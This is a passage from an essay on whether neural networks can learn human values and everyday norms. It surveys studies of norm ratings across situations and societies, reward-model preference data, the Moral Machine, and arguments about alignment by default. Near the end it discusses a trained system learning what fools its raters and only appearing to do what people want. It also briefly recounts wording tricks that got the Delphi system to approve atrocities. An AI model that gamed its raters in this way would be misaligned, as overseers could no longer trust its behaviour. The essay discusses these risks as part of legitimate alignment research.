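This takes 51 numbers: the overall average, 36 scores for the behaviours and 14 for the situations. Each set of scores sums to zero, so the last score in each can be worked out from the others. The full table has 555 numbers, so a second-order rule can use up to 504 more to describe how particular behaviours suit particular situations.

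The gap between two behaviours' ratings depended on the situation, so the norms were not purely additive. Averaged across all 15 situations, people rated drinking water 2.79 points higher than writing, but at a job interview the gap was only 0.45 points. Waving to a friend scored an average of 4.66 points higher than running, but only 2.57 points higher in one's own room.

*Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (Price and Bouffard, 1974) was the original study of this kind, with 52 students, 15 behaviours and 15 situations. Behaviours, situations and the interaction between them each explained a substantial part of the variance in the students' judgments.

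By a rough estimate from the newer data, the interaction accounts for about as much variance in ratings as the differences between behaviours. Eriksson and colleagues randomly split the 15 situations into groups of seven and eight, and calculated each behaviour's average rating in each group. Under an additive rule the two sets of averages would correlate almost perfectly, but in four such splits the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.92. With a correlation of r, the ratio of the interaction variance to the variance between behaviours is about 7.5(1 − r)/r, where 7.5 is the average group size. This gives a ratio between 0.65 and 1.5.

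An additive rule would then explain at least 40 to 60% of the variance in the 555 averages, and more if some situations are much stricter overall than others. But it could hardly match GPT-4.5's 89%. Even with the smallest estimate of the interaction, matching that figure would require situations to typically differ from the overall average by about three points, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 9. So GPT-4.5 must have learned a good deal about which behaviours suit which situations.

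The interaction may also take fewer than 504 separate numbers to describe. *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* grouped the behaviours and situations in a similar grid by how alike their ratings were. It found four groups of each, and some groups of behaviours were appropriate only in particular groups of situations. If the 37-by-15 grid could be grouped the same way, nine numbers would describe the interaction, plus about 100 bits to record which group each behaviour and situation belongs to.

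A much larger survey suggests an explanation for such groupings. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in ten situations. They also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The options included that it is vulgar, that it is inconsiderate and that it lacks sense.

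How vulgar a behaviour seems depends mostly on the behaviour itself, which alone explained 91% of the variation in how often people called it vulgar. Kissing, for example, seems more vulgar than talking almost everywhere. Whether a behaviour makes sense depends mostly on the situation. Reading a newspaper makes sense on a bus but not at the cinema, and the behaviour alone explained only 21% of the variation in how often people called it senseless. The sum of how inconsiderate and how senseless a behaviour seemed in each situation explained about 90% of the variation in its appropriateness across situations.

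This looks like the umbrella case, where a complicated pattern becomes simple given the right variables. But the 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the variables are themselves human judgments. People who already think a behaviour is wrong in a library will readily find something wrong with it. A learner still has to work out what counts as inconsiderate.

### Norms in ninety societies

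Adding societies to the behaviours and situations gives a table of 13,500 cells, but most of it is repetitive. Eriksson and colleagues found that norms vary far more across situations than across societies, and that people in very different societies largely agree about which behaviours are vulgar or inconsiderate. Someone who learned the everyday norms of one country could therefore predict those of another fairly well.

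Language models do about as well as this would suggest. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each society. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Within a society, their estimates for the 150 scenarios correlated with the survey results at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. But a model could score high on this measure by giving the same answers for every society.

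Predicting which societies are more accepting of a given scenario, such as singing on a bus, is a harder test. The average correlation here was only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in the data. The models also predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as those in the survey. Within each society, however, the models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, so a general habit of giving cautious answers doesn't explain the result.

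Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In all four models, the more often people called a behaviour vulgar, the better the model identified which societies accept it, even after allowing for how much societies differ. One possible reason is that people write a lot about where it is acceptable to kiss in public, and very little about where it is acceptable to talk. People have little reason to write down conventions that everyone around them already follows, so a learner that relies on text may miss the norms that local children find easiest to learn.

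It is less clear that the models do worse on poorly documented societies. They made smaller errors for more developed countries, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.77 between error and a standard index of development. But most of this difference disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger grounds for concern. It compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with surveys of 90,802 people, and found that the models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East.

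Asking models in the local language helps a little. In a test with 16 societies, it raised the correlations across societies by 0.04 to 0.12. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether the question was in English or Arabic. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) similarly found that their model's civic and moral judgments varied with the language but did not preserve the real differences between nations.

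Despite these low scores, the differences between cultures are probably simple enough for a neural network to represent. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, used a short formula to explain 76% of the variance in norms about 19 morally contentious behaviours in 42 societies. The formula uses how much moral concern a behaviour raises, what type of concern that is, and how sensitive each society is to each type. If type takes one number per behaviour and sensitivity takes one per society, the formula uses about 80 numbers to approximate a table of 798. Everyday behaviours may be less regular than these contentious ones.

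The models may therefore lack data, or they may have learned more about other societies than their numerical estimates reflect. Eriksson and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Their survey is also an imperfect standard of comparison because it used convenience samples, mostly of students, though GPT-5's accuracy hardly improved when they asked it specifically about students. Few people could describe the norms of 90 societies either, so the low correlations don't show that networks are worse at this than human learners.

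### Norms that change

Data about social norms can go out of date, unlike data about falling objects, because norms change and physical laws don't. Everyday norms change slowly, though. Eriksson and colleagues compared their survey with one from 2000–2003 that covered many of the same scenarios. In the 22 societies they compared, the overall pattern was remarkably similar, with small but consistent changes. People in all of them had become more accepting of crying, by an average of 0.56 points on a six-point scale, and in most societies they had become less accepting of flirting and arguing.

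Over a longer period, American ratings have moved in a direction that people might have predicted. Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings of 14 of their behaviours with ratings from 1974, and found that approval had fallen most for those that disturb or threaten other people, such as fighting and arguing. This is suggestive at best, because there were so few behaviours and the earlier sample included only students.

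Language models are poor at reconstructing such changes. In the 2026 study of 90 societies, the researchers also asked the four models to estimate ratings for 2003, and compared the implied changes with the real ones. They excluded listening to music on headphones, where the change is well known. On the remaining 110 scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right 62% of the time. The other three got it right 45 to 50% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing that people had become more permissive.

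## What preference and moral-judgment data look like

To teach values, AI developers mostly train reward models on thousands or millions of choices between two answers to the same question. They rarely use ratings of behavior, such as how people act on buses. How easily a network learns values from choices between answers depends on how many considerations drive the choices, how consistent each person is, and how much people disagree with each other.

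Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives them. This is the formula used earlier for the energies of cat and dog pictures, with the sign reversed, so a two-point lead again means a probability of 88%.

In most reward models, a language model turns the answer into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights define one direction in the space of embeddings. The weighted sum is a first-order rule, but the embedding already contains much of what the language model knows about the answer. Measurements on embeddings are therefore about how complex preferences are given a world model, K(V|W), not how complex they are from scratch.

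### A few features carry most of the signal

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for simple features that explain people's choices in seven public datasets. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. For each remaining comparison, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and trained a small network to describe the difference using a set of 32 features, only about four of which applied to a typical pair. A language model then put the features into words, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request".

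Predictions from the 32 features scored 0.672 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model with three billion parameters scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* similarly reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets.

The features were simple, but people in different datasets wanted opposite things. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while the raters in two other datasets disliked them. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A network trained on both gets conflicting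 training signals unless it can identify which group a comparison came from.

Movva and colleagues also point out that a comparison can reveal a preference only if the two answers differ in the relevant way. If both answers always express secular values, for example, the data can't be used to tell whether people prefer secular or traditional ones. Preferences may therefore look simpler than they are, partly because of how developers generate the answers.

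Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used a more mechanical method, applying principal component analysis to the differences between preferred and rejected answers in 550,000 comparisons. This analysis finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the first component alone was right 86.9% of the time for the larger of two reward models, compared with 86.2% for weights trained in the usual way. For the smaller model, the figures were 73.5% and 73.3%.

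Later components were better at judging particular qualities. In the smaller model, one component picked the funnier answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the trained weights. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 components after seeing the scores, which inflates the result. But if all 100 had been guessing, the best would have scored only about 65% on a test of about 80 examples. A bigger caveat is that both networks were already reward models, so earlier training had arranged their embeddings around human preferences.

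In *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of preferences between spoken answers, an equally weighted sum of people's judgments on five qualities predicted the majority's overall choice about 92% of the time. This is partly because people who like an answer overall are likely to rate its separate qualities highly too.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in moral dilemmas, then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. These dimensions captured 15% of the variation among the options' embeddings, compared with about 26% for the ten directions that capture the most variation. Yet the named dimensions predicted people's choices at least as well as those ten directions, and 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions, after 20 choices per person.

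Most differences between two options therefore don't matter to the people choosing between them, and it is hard to know which ones do. In an example from Wojtowicz and colleagues, a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, not names that come early in the alphabet, but the choice alone fits both explanations. The language model had the right inductive bias because it had learned from text what reasons people give. When participants could also strike out the model's wrong guesses about their reasons, accuracy rose by another 4.5 points.

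### Whom a self-driving car should save

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) compared short rules with a neural network on the 15 million decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

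| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A value for each of 20 kinds of character | 71.9% |
| Both of the above (22 numbers) | 75.6% |
| The same, with further principles added | 76.8% |
| Neural network (over 3,000 parameters) | 76.8% |
| Table of the most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The 22-number rule adds up the values of the characters on each side and subtracts the penalties. It achieved 96% of the network's improvement over guessing, so these judgments are close to additive.

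To find the missing principles, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the short rule and the network disagreed most. They didn't compare the rule directly with people's answers, because the largest errors in that comparison were often flukes. In one dilemma, for example, over 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26% chose to kill the humans.

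The comparison with the network showed that people put humans before animals even when the humans were crossing illegally and the car would have to swerve. Criminals were a partial exception, since people in a follow-up experiment saved them over dogs 11 to 28% less often than they saved other humans over dogs. People were also more lenient about illegal crossing if the group was all children.

A principle such as "humans before animals" is very high-order when expressed in terms of individual characters, because one has to check every character to know whether a dilemma sets humans against animals. Agrawal and colleagues describe such principles as at least as complex as twenty-way interactions. The principle is short if "human" and "animal" are variables. Adding such variables helped the network when it had little data but made almost no difference when it had a lot, which suggests that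 it had learned them from the data.

The Moral Machine is an easy case, however, because its designers chose the 20 characters and the two other facts, and participants knew nothing else about the situation. Someone deciding whether to report a friend's tax fraud has to work out which facts matter.

Delphi was an early attempt to train a model to make moral judgments about situations described in ordinary language. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, released it in 2021 after training a language model on about 1.7 million judgments. Its verdicts matched people's in most everyday cases, but small changes in wording could reverse them. Users of a public demonstration found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make it rate atrocities as acceptable. General-purpose language models, such as those that predict everyday norms very well, have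 since largely replaced such specialised systems.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Even a perfect model of people's judgments would make many mistakes on data like these, because people give different answers to the same question. Suppose that two people judging the same comparison agree 73% of the time, and that each independently gives the majority answer with probability p. They agree if both give the majority answer or neither does, so

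p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73,

and p is about 0.84. A model that always predicts the majority answer will then match a single person's choice 84% of the time. No model can do better without information about the person.

This calculation assumes that every comparison is equally hard. If instead everyone agrees on 46% of the comparisons and the other 54% are coin tosses, two people still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is only 73%. Other mixtures of easy and hard comparisons give ceilings between these two, so an agreement rate of 73% shows only that the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

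The accuracy ceiling is higher if the model predicts a panel's majority view. If each person has an 84% chance of siding with the wider majority on every comparison, the majority of three people matches it 93% of the time. Averaging over many people removes most of the remaining error.

Small panels can also make people look more predictable than they are. The table in the Moral Machine study was right 80.4% of the time, but Agrawal and colleagues tested it on the same answers they had used to build it. If three people answer a dilemma by tossing coins, the most common answer will match 75% of their answers on average, even though each answer is random. The true ceiling is therefore probably below 80.4%, and the neural network's 76.8% may be close to it.

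Random error also means that a learner needs more examples, though it doesn't make the values themselves more complex. An answer that is right 84% of the time carries about 0.37 bits of information instead of one. On the imaginary island, four reliable verdicts could identify Ana's list among the 16. With verdicts this noisy, a learner would need at least 11 on average.

### Random error and real differences

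When two people disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. An 84% majority could arise because everyone gives the usual answer 84% of the time, or because 84% of people always give it and the other 16% never do. Either way, two people would agree 73% of the time. Researchers can tell the cases apart by asking the same person twice. The person's two answers would match 73% of the time in the first case and always in the second. In the second case, a model given the person's identity could reach 100% accuracy.

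In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) found real differences between people's tastes in ten datasets, in which about 20,000 people rated faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. A neural network estimated four numbers describing each person's taste from as few as 10 to 20 judgments. For facial attractiveness, knowing 20 of a person's ratings raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of other faces from 0.590 to 0.622. The gain was about three times as large for artworks. When people arranged faces by similarity, estimates from separate sets of the same person's judgments agreed well (0.77), which wouldn't happen if the differences between people were random error.

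The differences were also simple in form. People judging faces mostly agreed about which direction was better on each dimension, but gave the dimensions different weights. Accounting for each person's quirks about particular faces didn't improve predictions for faces the network hadn't seen. For artworks, some people's weights had the opposite sign. In one sample, 28% of raters disagreed with the majority about whether they preferred abstract or figurative art, though the share was much smaller when other people rated the same works.

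These are matters of taste and perception, but differences are harder to find in the data developers use to train chatbots. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model in which each person's preferences are the sum of a shared direction and a personal deviation. They used data from PRISM, which has raters from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, which has raters from five.

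On Community Alignment, the fitted model predicted 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the ready-made reward model the researchers started from. Removing the personal deviations changed this by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all of the gain came from the shared direction. Results on PRISM were similar. Fitting a deviation to five of a new person's choices made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate, because the deviation mostly captured noise. An older method the researchers tested overfitted even more, fitting 99.5% of its training choices but predicting only 61% of new ones.

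The method for finding personal preferences was tested on artificial raters who often wanted opposite things. A single shared direction predicted 52% of these raters' choices, and directions fitted to each rater predicted 91%. The method therefore works when raters differ strongly, though it could miss weaker differences.

Asking people about themselves doesn't seem to help much either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a model that used the same feature weights for everyone predicted 65.6% of choices between AI answers. Adding people's demographic details, stated priorities or reasons didn't improve its predictions.

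Movva and colleagues, by contrast, found that a few examples per person were enough to improve predictions on Community Alignment when they gave each person their own weights on selected readable features. This may be because a few well-chosen features leave less room to fit noise than directions in a space of 4,096 numbers. The amount of data also matters. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that a reward model trained only on one person's choices needs over 500 comparisons to reach full performance. The typical person in Eldagla and colleagues' Community Alignment sample supplied 225.

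In these datasets, people's general preferences are fairly easy to learn, but it is much harder to learn how one person differs from the rest. It is still unclear how much of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference. Researchers could find out by showing the same people the same comparisons again a few weeks later.

### What diversity costs in examples

A network may also have to learn many values at once, such as honesty, compassion and caution. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analysed how this affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

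In their simplified setting there are K values. Each has one cluster of statements that fit it and one cluster of statements that conflict with it, and the network sees Q examples from each cluster. Under certain conditions, the error rate on new statements is very probably at most

2KQ² e^(−Q^(1/4)/6).

Once Q is large, a small increase in examples per value can make up for a large increase in the number of values, because the number of values only multiplies the bound, while the number of examples also appears in the exponent.

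Im and Li revised the analysis in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2025). According to a summary on Papernotes, the revised version shows that the number of examples needed per value grows only with the logarithm of the number of values. If it were exactly proportional to that logarithm, going from 16 values to 32 would require a quarter more examples of each value and 2.5 times as many examples in total.

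The trend predicted by the 2024 formula is more useful than its numbers. Taken literally, the formula guarantees nothing until each cluster has over five billion examples, because with fewer than that, its upper limit on the error rate is above 100%. Im and Li also trained a real language model on between one and 16 personality traits and views. As the theory predicts, the model learned more slowly when there were more of them.

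The theory also assumes that the values don't interfere with one another. Each has its own direction in the embeddings, at right angles to the others, and the correct response to a statement is always the same. This might roughly describe learning about honesty and caution. But when two people want opposite things from the same answer, the assumption fails, and no number of examples will produce one score that suits both.

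Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that standard training methods assume a single set of preferences, so it isn't clear that they satisfy users even on average. A single comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Suppose six people each value long answers one point more than short ones, and four people each value them five points less. Giving everyone long answers, as the majority prefers, leaves the group 14 points worse off than giving everyone short ones.

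### Whether more data and larger models help

Larger language models trained on more text predict text better, and the improvement follows a regular pattern. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether predictions of human preferences improve in the same way. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Each comparison paired two replies to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as better.

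They then measured the models' loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the preferred answer, on three kinds of test:

- **Flawed answers.** Some answers were well written but wrong, incomplete or off the point. For all three models, loss fell as a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion.
- **Objective questions.** On questions about mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, the largest model improved steadily. The middle one improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
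- **Subjective choices.** When the test was to predict which answer people or GPT-4 liked better, loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, whatever the size of the model.

The models learned easy patterns before hard ones, as networks do with images and text. Very early in training, a model correctly predicted the voters' choice in 82% of the pairs where they preferred the longer reply, but in only 57% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Nearly all the later improvement was on the second group.

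Some of what the models learned applied across topics. A model trained only on comparisons from the mathematics forum predicted people's general preferences between chatbot answers as well as one trained on all the forums (62.9% versus 62.8%).

Human comparisons may not be necessary for part of this. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, researchers trained reward models on the beginnings and endings of web documents, presumably by teaching them to score a real ending above a substitute. Training on 11 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly about mathematics, raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points. The gains were largest for mathematics, at up to 16.1 points, but the models also improved on safety questions.

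This suggests that much of what reward models learn is whether an answer is correct and makes sense, which is knowledge about the world more than about values. The subjective tests are closer to measuring values, so it matters why the models stopped improving on them.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is the cause. As their models trained, they relied less on length and formatting, while many human raters and GPT-4 still favoured long, heavily formatted answers. Adjusting the scores for length, lists, headings and bold type made a large difference to the results for members of the public and for GPT-4, and the largest model then mostly did better than the middle one. But style is at most part of the explanation, because more training data still didn't help. The adjustment also barely changed the results on a test set labelled by trained experts, which showed no improvement with more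 data either.

**Noise** limits how far loss can fall, and can make it rise if a model becomes overconfident. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives A 95% has a loss of 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each answer 50%, even though both models correctly rate A as more likely to be preferred. But when Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, they also rescaled the models' scores to fit each test set, which largely corrects for overconfidence. The models had not reached the limit set by noise either, since further training on other data made them more accurate.

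That further training is also evidence that subjective preferences are learnable. Wang and colleagues trained the largest model on three other preference datasets, with and without first training it on the forum data, and tested how well it predicted the public's choices between chatbot answers.

| Further training | Without forum data | With forum data |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons | 64.8% | 66.7% |
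| 100,000 comparisons | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| 800,000 comparisons | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The three datasets contain different kinds of data as well as different amounts, so the improvement from top to bottom may not be due to quantity alone. Still, the model could clearly learn more about these preferences, and the forum data helped. The most likely explanation for the flat results is that forum voters and the people in the subjective tests want partly different things. If so, more votes would teach a network what forum users want, but this would help it predict other people's choices only where the two groups' preferences overlap.

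## Picking out human values within a model of the world

A game with 100 positions and 10 possible moves in each has 1,000 combinations of position and move. A complete table of how the game works lists, for each combination, the probability of ending up in each of the 100 positions. These probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the other 99, and the table needs 99,000 independent numbers. A table of rewards, which lists how much the player wants to make each move in each position, needs only 1,000.

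By this count, the player's values should be far easier to learn than the game, but a learner can't see the rewards. It can fill in the first table by repeatedly watching where each move leads, but it has to infer the second from the player's choices, and many different tables fit the same choices.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

Ben takes an umbrella when the forecast is rain and leaves it at home when the forecast is sun. Two explanations fit:

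- Ben likes staying dry in the rain and having his hands free in the sun, and he always picks the option he likes more.
- Ben likes getting soaked in the rain and carrying an umbrella in the sun, and he always picks the option he likes less.

The second explanation is absurd, but it predicts Ben's behaviour as well as the first. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) generalises the problem. It describes behaviour as a planner applied to a reward. The reward is what a person wants, and the planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's mistakes and biases. Even a learner that predicts every action perfectly cannot recover the reward, because for any reward, some planner would produce the same actions.

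This is another no-free-lunch result, and the usual way out is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

- Ben wants nothing, and his planner follows a fixed list of actions.
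- Ben wants only to do whatever is on the list, and does it.
- Ben wants only to avoid whatever is on the list, and always does what he least wants.

Each needs only a line or two of code on top of the program for the behaviour. A sensible explanation needs more, because it has to identify Ben's mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to treat this effect as a bias, treat paying extra for better chocolate as a preference, and give the size of each. The behaviour alone doesn't settle what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference, and people from different cultures disagree about it.

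Learners can resolve some other ambiguities about rewards by watching people in many situations, but not this one, because someone who always does the opposite of what he wants can do so in every situation. The ambiguity matters because, whatever an AI does without knowing someone's reward, there is some possible reward for which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

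### Whether simplicity can help after all

Critics reply that the same argument would prevent physicists from finding the laws of nature. One could describe the universe as an empty beginning plus a single law that lists everything that happens afterwards. This description fits all the data and is barely longer than the shortest program for the history of the universe. Simplicity can still favour the real laws if they are the shortest program, because the alternative description then has to contain them and add something.

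The shortest program for Ben's behaviour might likewise consist of what he wants and how he pursues it. The three absurd explanations would then each be slightly longer than the sensible one. Even a small difference could matter, because an idealised learner that halves a program's probability for each extra bit would favour a program ten bits shorter by about 1,000 to one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a sensible explanation is complicated, but they would also need to show that something simpler produces the same behaviour.

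This reply works well against the three absurd explanations, but less well against the idea that Ben likes getting soaked. Engineers can write the same program to maximise a reward or to minimise a cost, and the program's length doesn't show which description is right. Only one bit of information is missing, but we can't get it by watching Ben, however long we watch.

Another difficulty is that a brain may not have separate parts for wanting and planning. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might then have many parts, and people would have to decide which an AI should serve and which it should improve on. Armstrong accepts that dividing people into a planner and a reward is a way of treating them, not a natural fact about them.

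Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are. They point out that people judge what others want and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. This is encouraging for language models, because novels, letters and advice columns contain many sentences such as "he wanted to stop, but he couldn't help himself". A network that predicts these sentences well has learned to make much the same judgments. But talking is behaviour too, and a man who always does the opposite of what he wants might also say the opposite of what he means. The learner therefore still needs the short assumption that people mostly mean what they say, which doesn't follow from the data.

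### Which rewards different data can distinguish

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what a learner can find out if it already knows how people turn wants into choices. In their version, a reward can also depend on where a move leads. The reward table for the game then has 100,000 entries, slightly more than the table describing how the game works. So even in the opening count, values take fewer entries only if people don't care about a move's outcome separately from the move itself.

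With unlimited data, people's choices between short stretches of behaviour can determine the reward for every move possible in the game, provided they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, in which close calls lead to more mistakes. The rate of mistakes shows how much better one option is than the other. If someone picks the better option 88% of the time, for example, it is better by two points. If they never made a mistake, their choices would show only which option is better. This depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formula describes, which they probably don't.

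Comparisons of whole games reveal slightly less, since they can't show whether a player gets a bonus for entering a position and loses the same amount on leaving it. This rarely matters, because such a bonus doesn't change which plan is best.

Watching people act leaves a more serious ambiguity. Suppose Carla sometimes walks across a frozen pond, and the ice breaks half the time. She might value a dry crossing at +10 and a fall into the water at −10, or the other way round. Both average zero, so both predict the same behaviour. In a colder winter, when the ice holds 90% of the time, the averages become +8 and −8. If Carla wants to stay dry, a robot that had learned the opposite reward would then keep her off the safer ice.

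Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's results differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average value. The theorem requires rewards to depend on outcomes. The ambiguity disappears if they depend only on states and actions, but people plainly care about outcomes too, such as whether they fall in.

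Watching Carla at the pond in several winters would help reduce the ambiguity, as would asking her which outcome she prefers. A learner that already knew a lot about people might need neither, since it would consider it very unlikely that anyone enjoys falling into icy water. Its inductive bias would resolve the ambiguity that the data leave, so it matters whether training on ordinary data gives a network the right bias.

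### The case for alignment by default

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives a reason to hope so. A perfect simulation of a crowd, like the simulated forest, wouldn't show which patterns of molecules are people's wants. Wentworth calls the link between those patterns and wants the embedding of values in the model.

Real networks can't track every molecule, so they need summaries. Most details of a tree, such as the exact position of each cell, have no detectable effect on anything far away because random disturbances in between mask them. A network with limited capacity does best by keeping the few facts that do matter at a distance, so Wentworth expects many different networks to arrive at the same natural abstractions.

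Wentworth then argues that "human" is a natural abstraction like "tree", and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He bases his estimate of a 70% chance of a simple embedding on this argument.

Wentworth is much less hopeful about the last step, getting a system to use that embedding. Developers would train the system on some record of what people want, such as ratings, and every such record is imperfect. Suppose raters approve of accurate summaries but are sometimes fooled by confident ones. If the data are noisy enough for these errors to look random, the system may find it easiest to predict the ratings by using the concept it already has of what people want. But if there are enough data to show that confidence fools the raters, the system can predict the ratings better by learning what fools them. Wentworth warns that there may be no ratings good enough to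 point to human values yet bad enough to hide how the raters go wrong.

He gives this step a 10 to 20% chance if the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by 70% gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He thinks the most likely failure is a system that only appears to do what people want. He halves the estimate for the long run because the first successful system would also have to design successors that shared its values.

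Wentworth later said that the essay had failed to make an important distinction between human values and their inputs, the things people care about. He thinks the inputs are natural abstractions, and has put the probability of this at 85% or more, but he is agnostic about whether values themselves are. His main reason for doubt is how much values differ between cultures.

In the stolen umbrella case, the inputs are ownership and consent, which a model that predicts people probably represents anyway. But two towns with the same concepts could disagree about how bad it is to take an umbrella without consent, compared with letting a child get wet. The corrected claim is therefore substantially weaker, because a system could have all the right concepts and still weigh them wrongly.

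A commenter on the correction points out that calling values natural could mean either that many minds would form the concept independently or that they would form it after encountering humans. Many alien civilisations would invent the concept of a sphere, but few would think of the exact shape of a human body unless they met humans. Human values are probably like the body. A network trained only on data about stars and rocks wouldn't learn them, but representing them would help a network predict people. That is enough for finding values inside a network trained on human data, though it gives no reason to expect the network to share them.

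### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky is more doubtful that a network would represent values the way people do. In a 2024 comment to Wentworth, he predicted that an AI's concepts would match ours best for the purely predictive parts of nature, such as electrons, less well for concepts to do with action, and worst for what he called "heavily reflective concepts", including human values.

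A concept is reflective in this sense if its boundary depends partly on the mind that uses it. Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy depends on the reader as well as the proof, and a system that never experiences effort might have no such concept. It might instead sort problems by which of several methods solves them. Many things people value are reflective in a similar way, such as being happy, avoiding pain and keeping some control over their own futures.

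If this is right, it contradicts the usual hope about training on human data. Electrons are the same for every observer, so a learner can check its concept of them against the world. But a learner with a mind very different from ours might count different things as "dignity" or "fun" than we do, and not notice if the difference never affected its predictions.

The main reply is that representing what people want would usually improve a network's predictions, because people's behaviour depends on what they want. The same goes for what people say they want, even when they don't act on it, because what they say also affects what happens. It may even go for what they would want after more thought. Knowing what ideals people are trying to state helps predict how they struggle to state them, just as knowing the right answer helps predict students' mistakes in mathematics.

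Some commenters also doubt that values are reflective in any way that matters. Whether a couple is still married after an annulment may depend on whether a priest or a registrar is judging, but an outsider can learn both uses of the word "married" by treating them as facts about priests and registrars. Similarly, a biologist can learn what an animal likes without liking the same things.

Wentworth accepts part of Yudkowsky's argument. He expects that an AI could use the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict people, but wouldn't apply it to its own thinking as people do. This distinction seems right. The argument from reflective concepts is only a weak reason to think that networks will fail to *predict* or *represent* human values, because the relevant facts about human minds affect the data. It is a better reason for caution about whether networks will *adopt* those values,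 since a system can have an accurate concept of human tiredness and never be tired.

### Looking for values inside language models

Researchers can test part of this by looking inside trained networks, usually with a probe, a simple function like the one that recovered the gravitational force from the orbit network's activity. A probe is typically a weighted sum, so its weights define a direction, as they do in a reward model.

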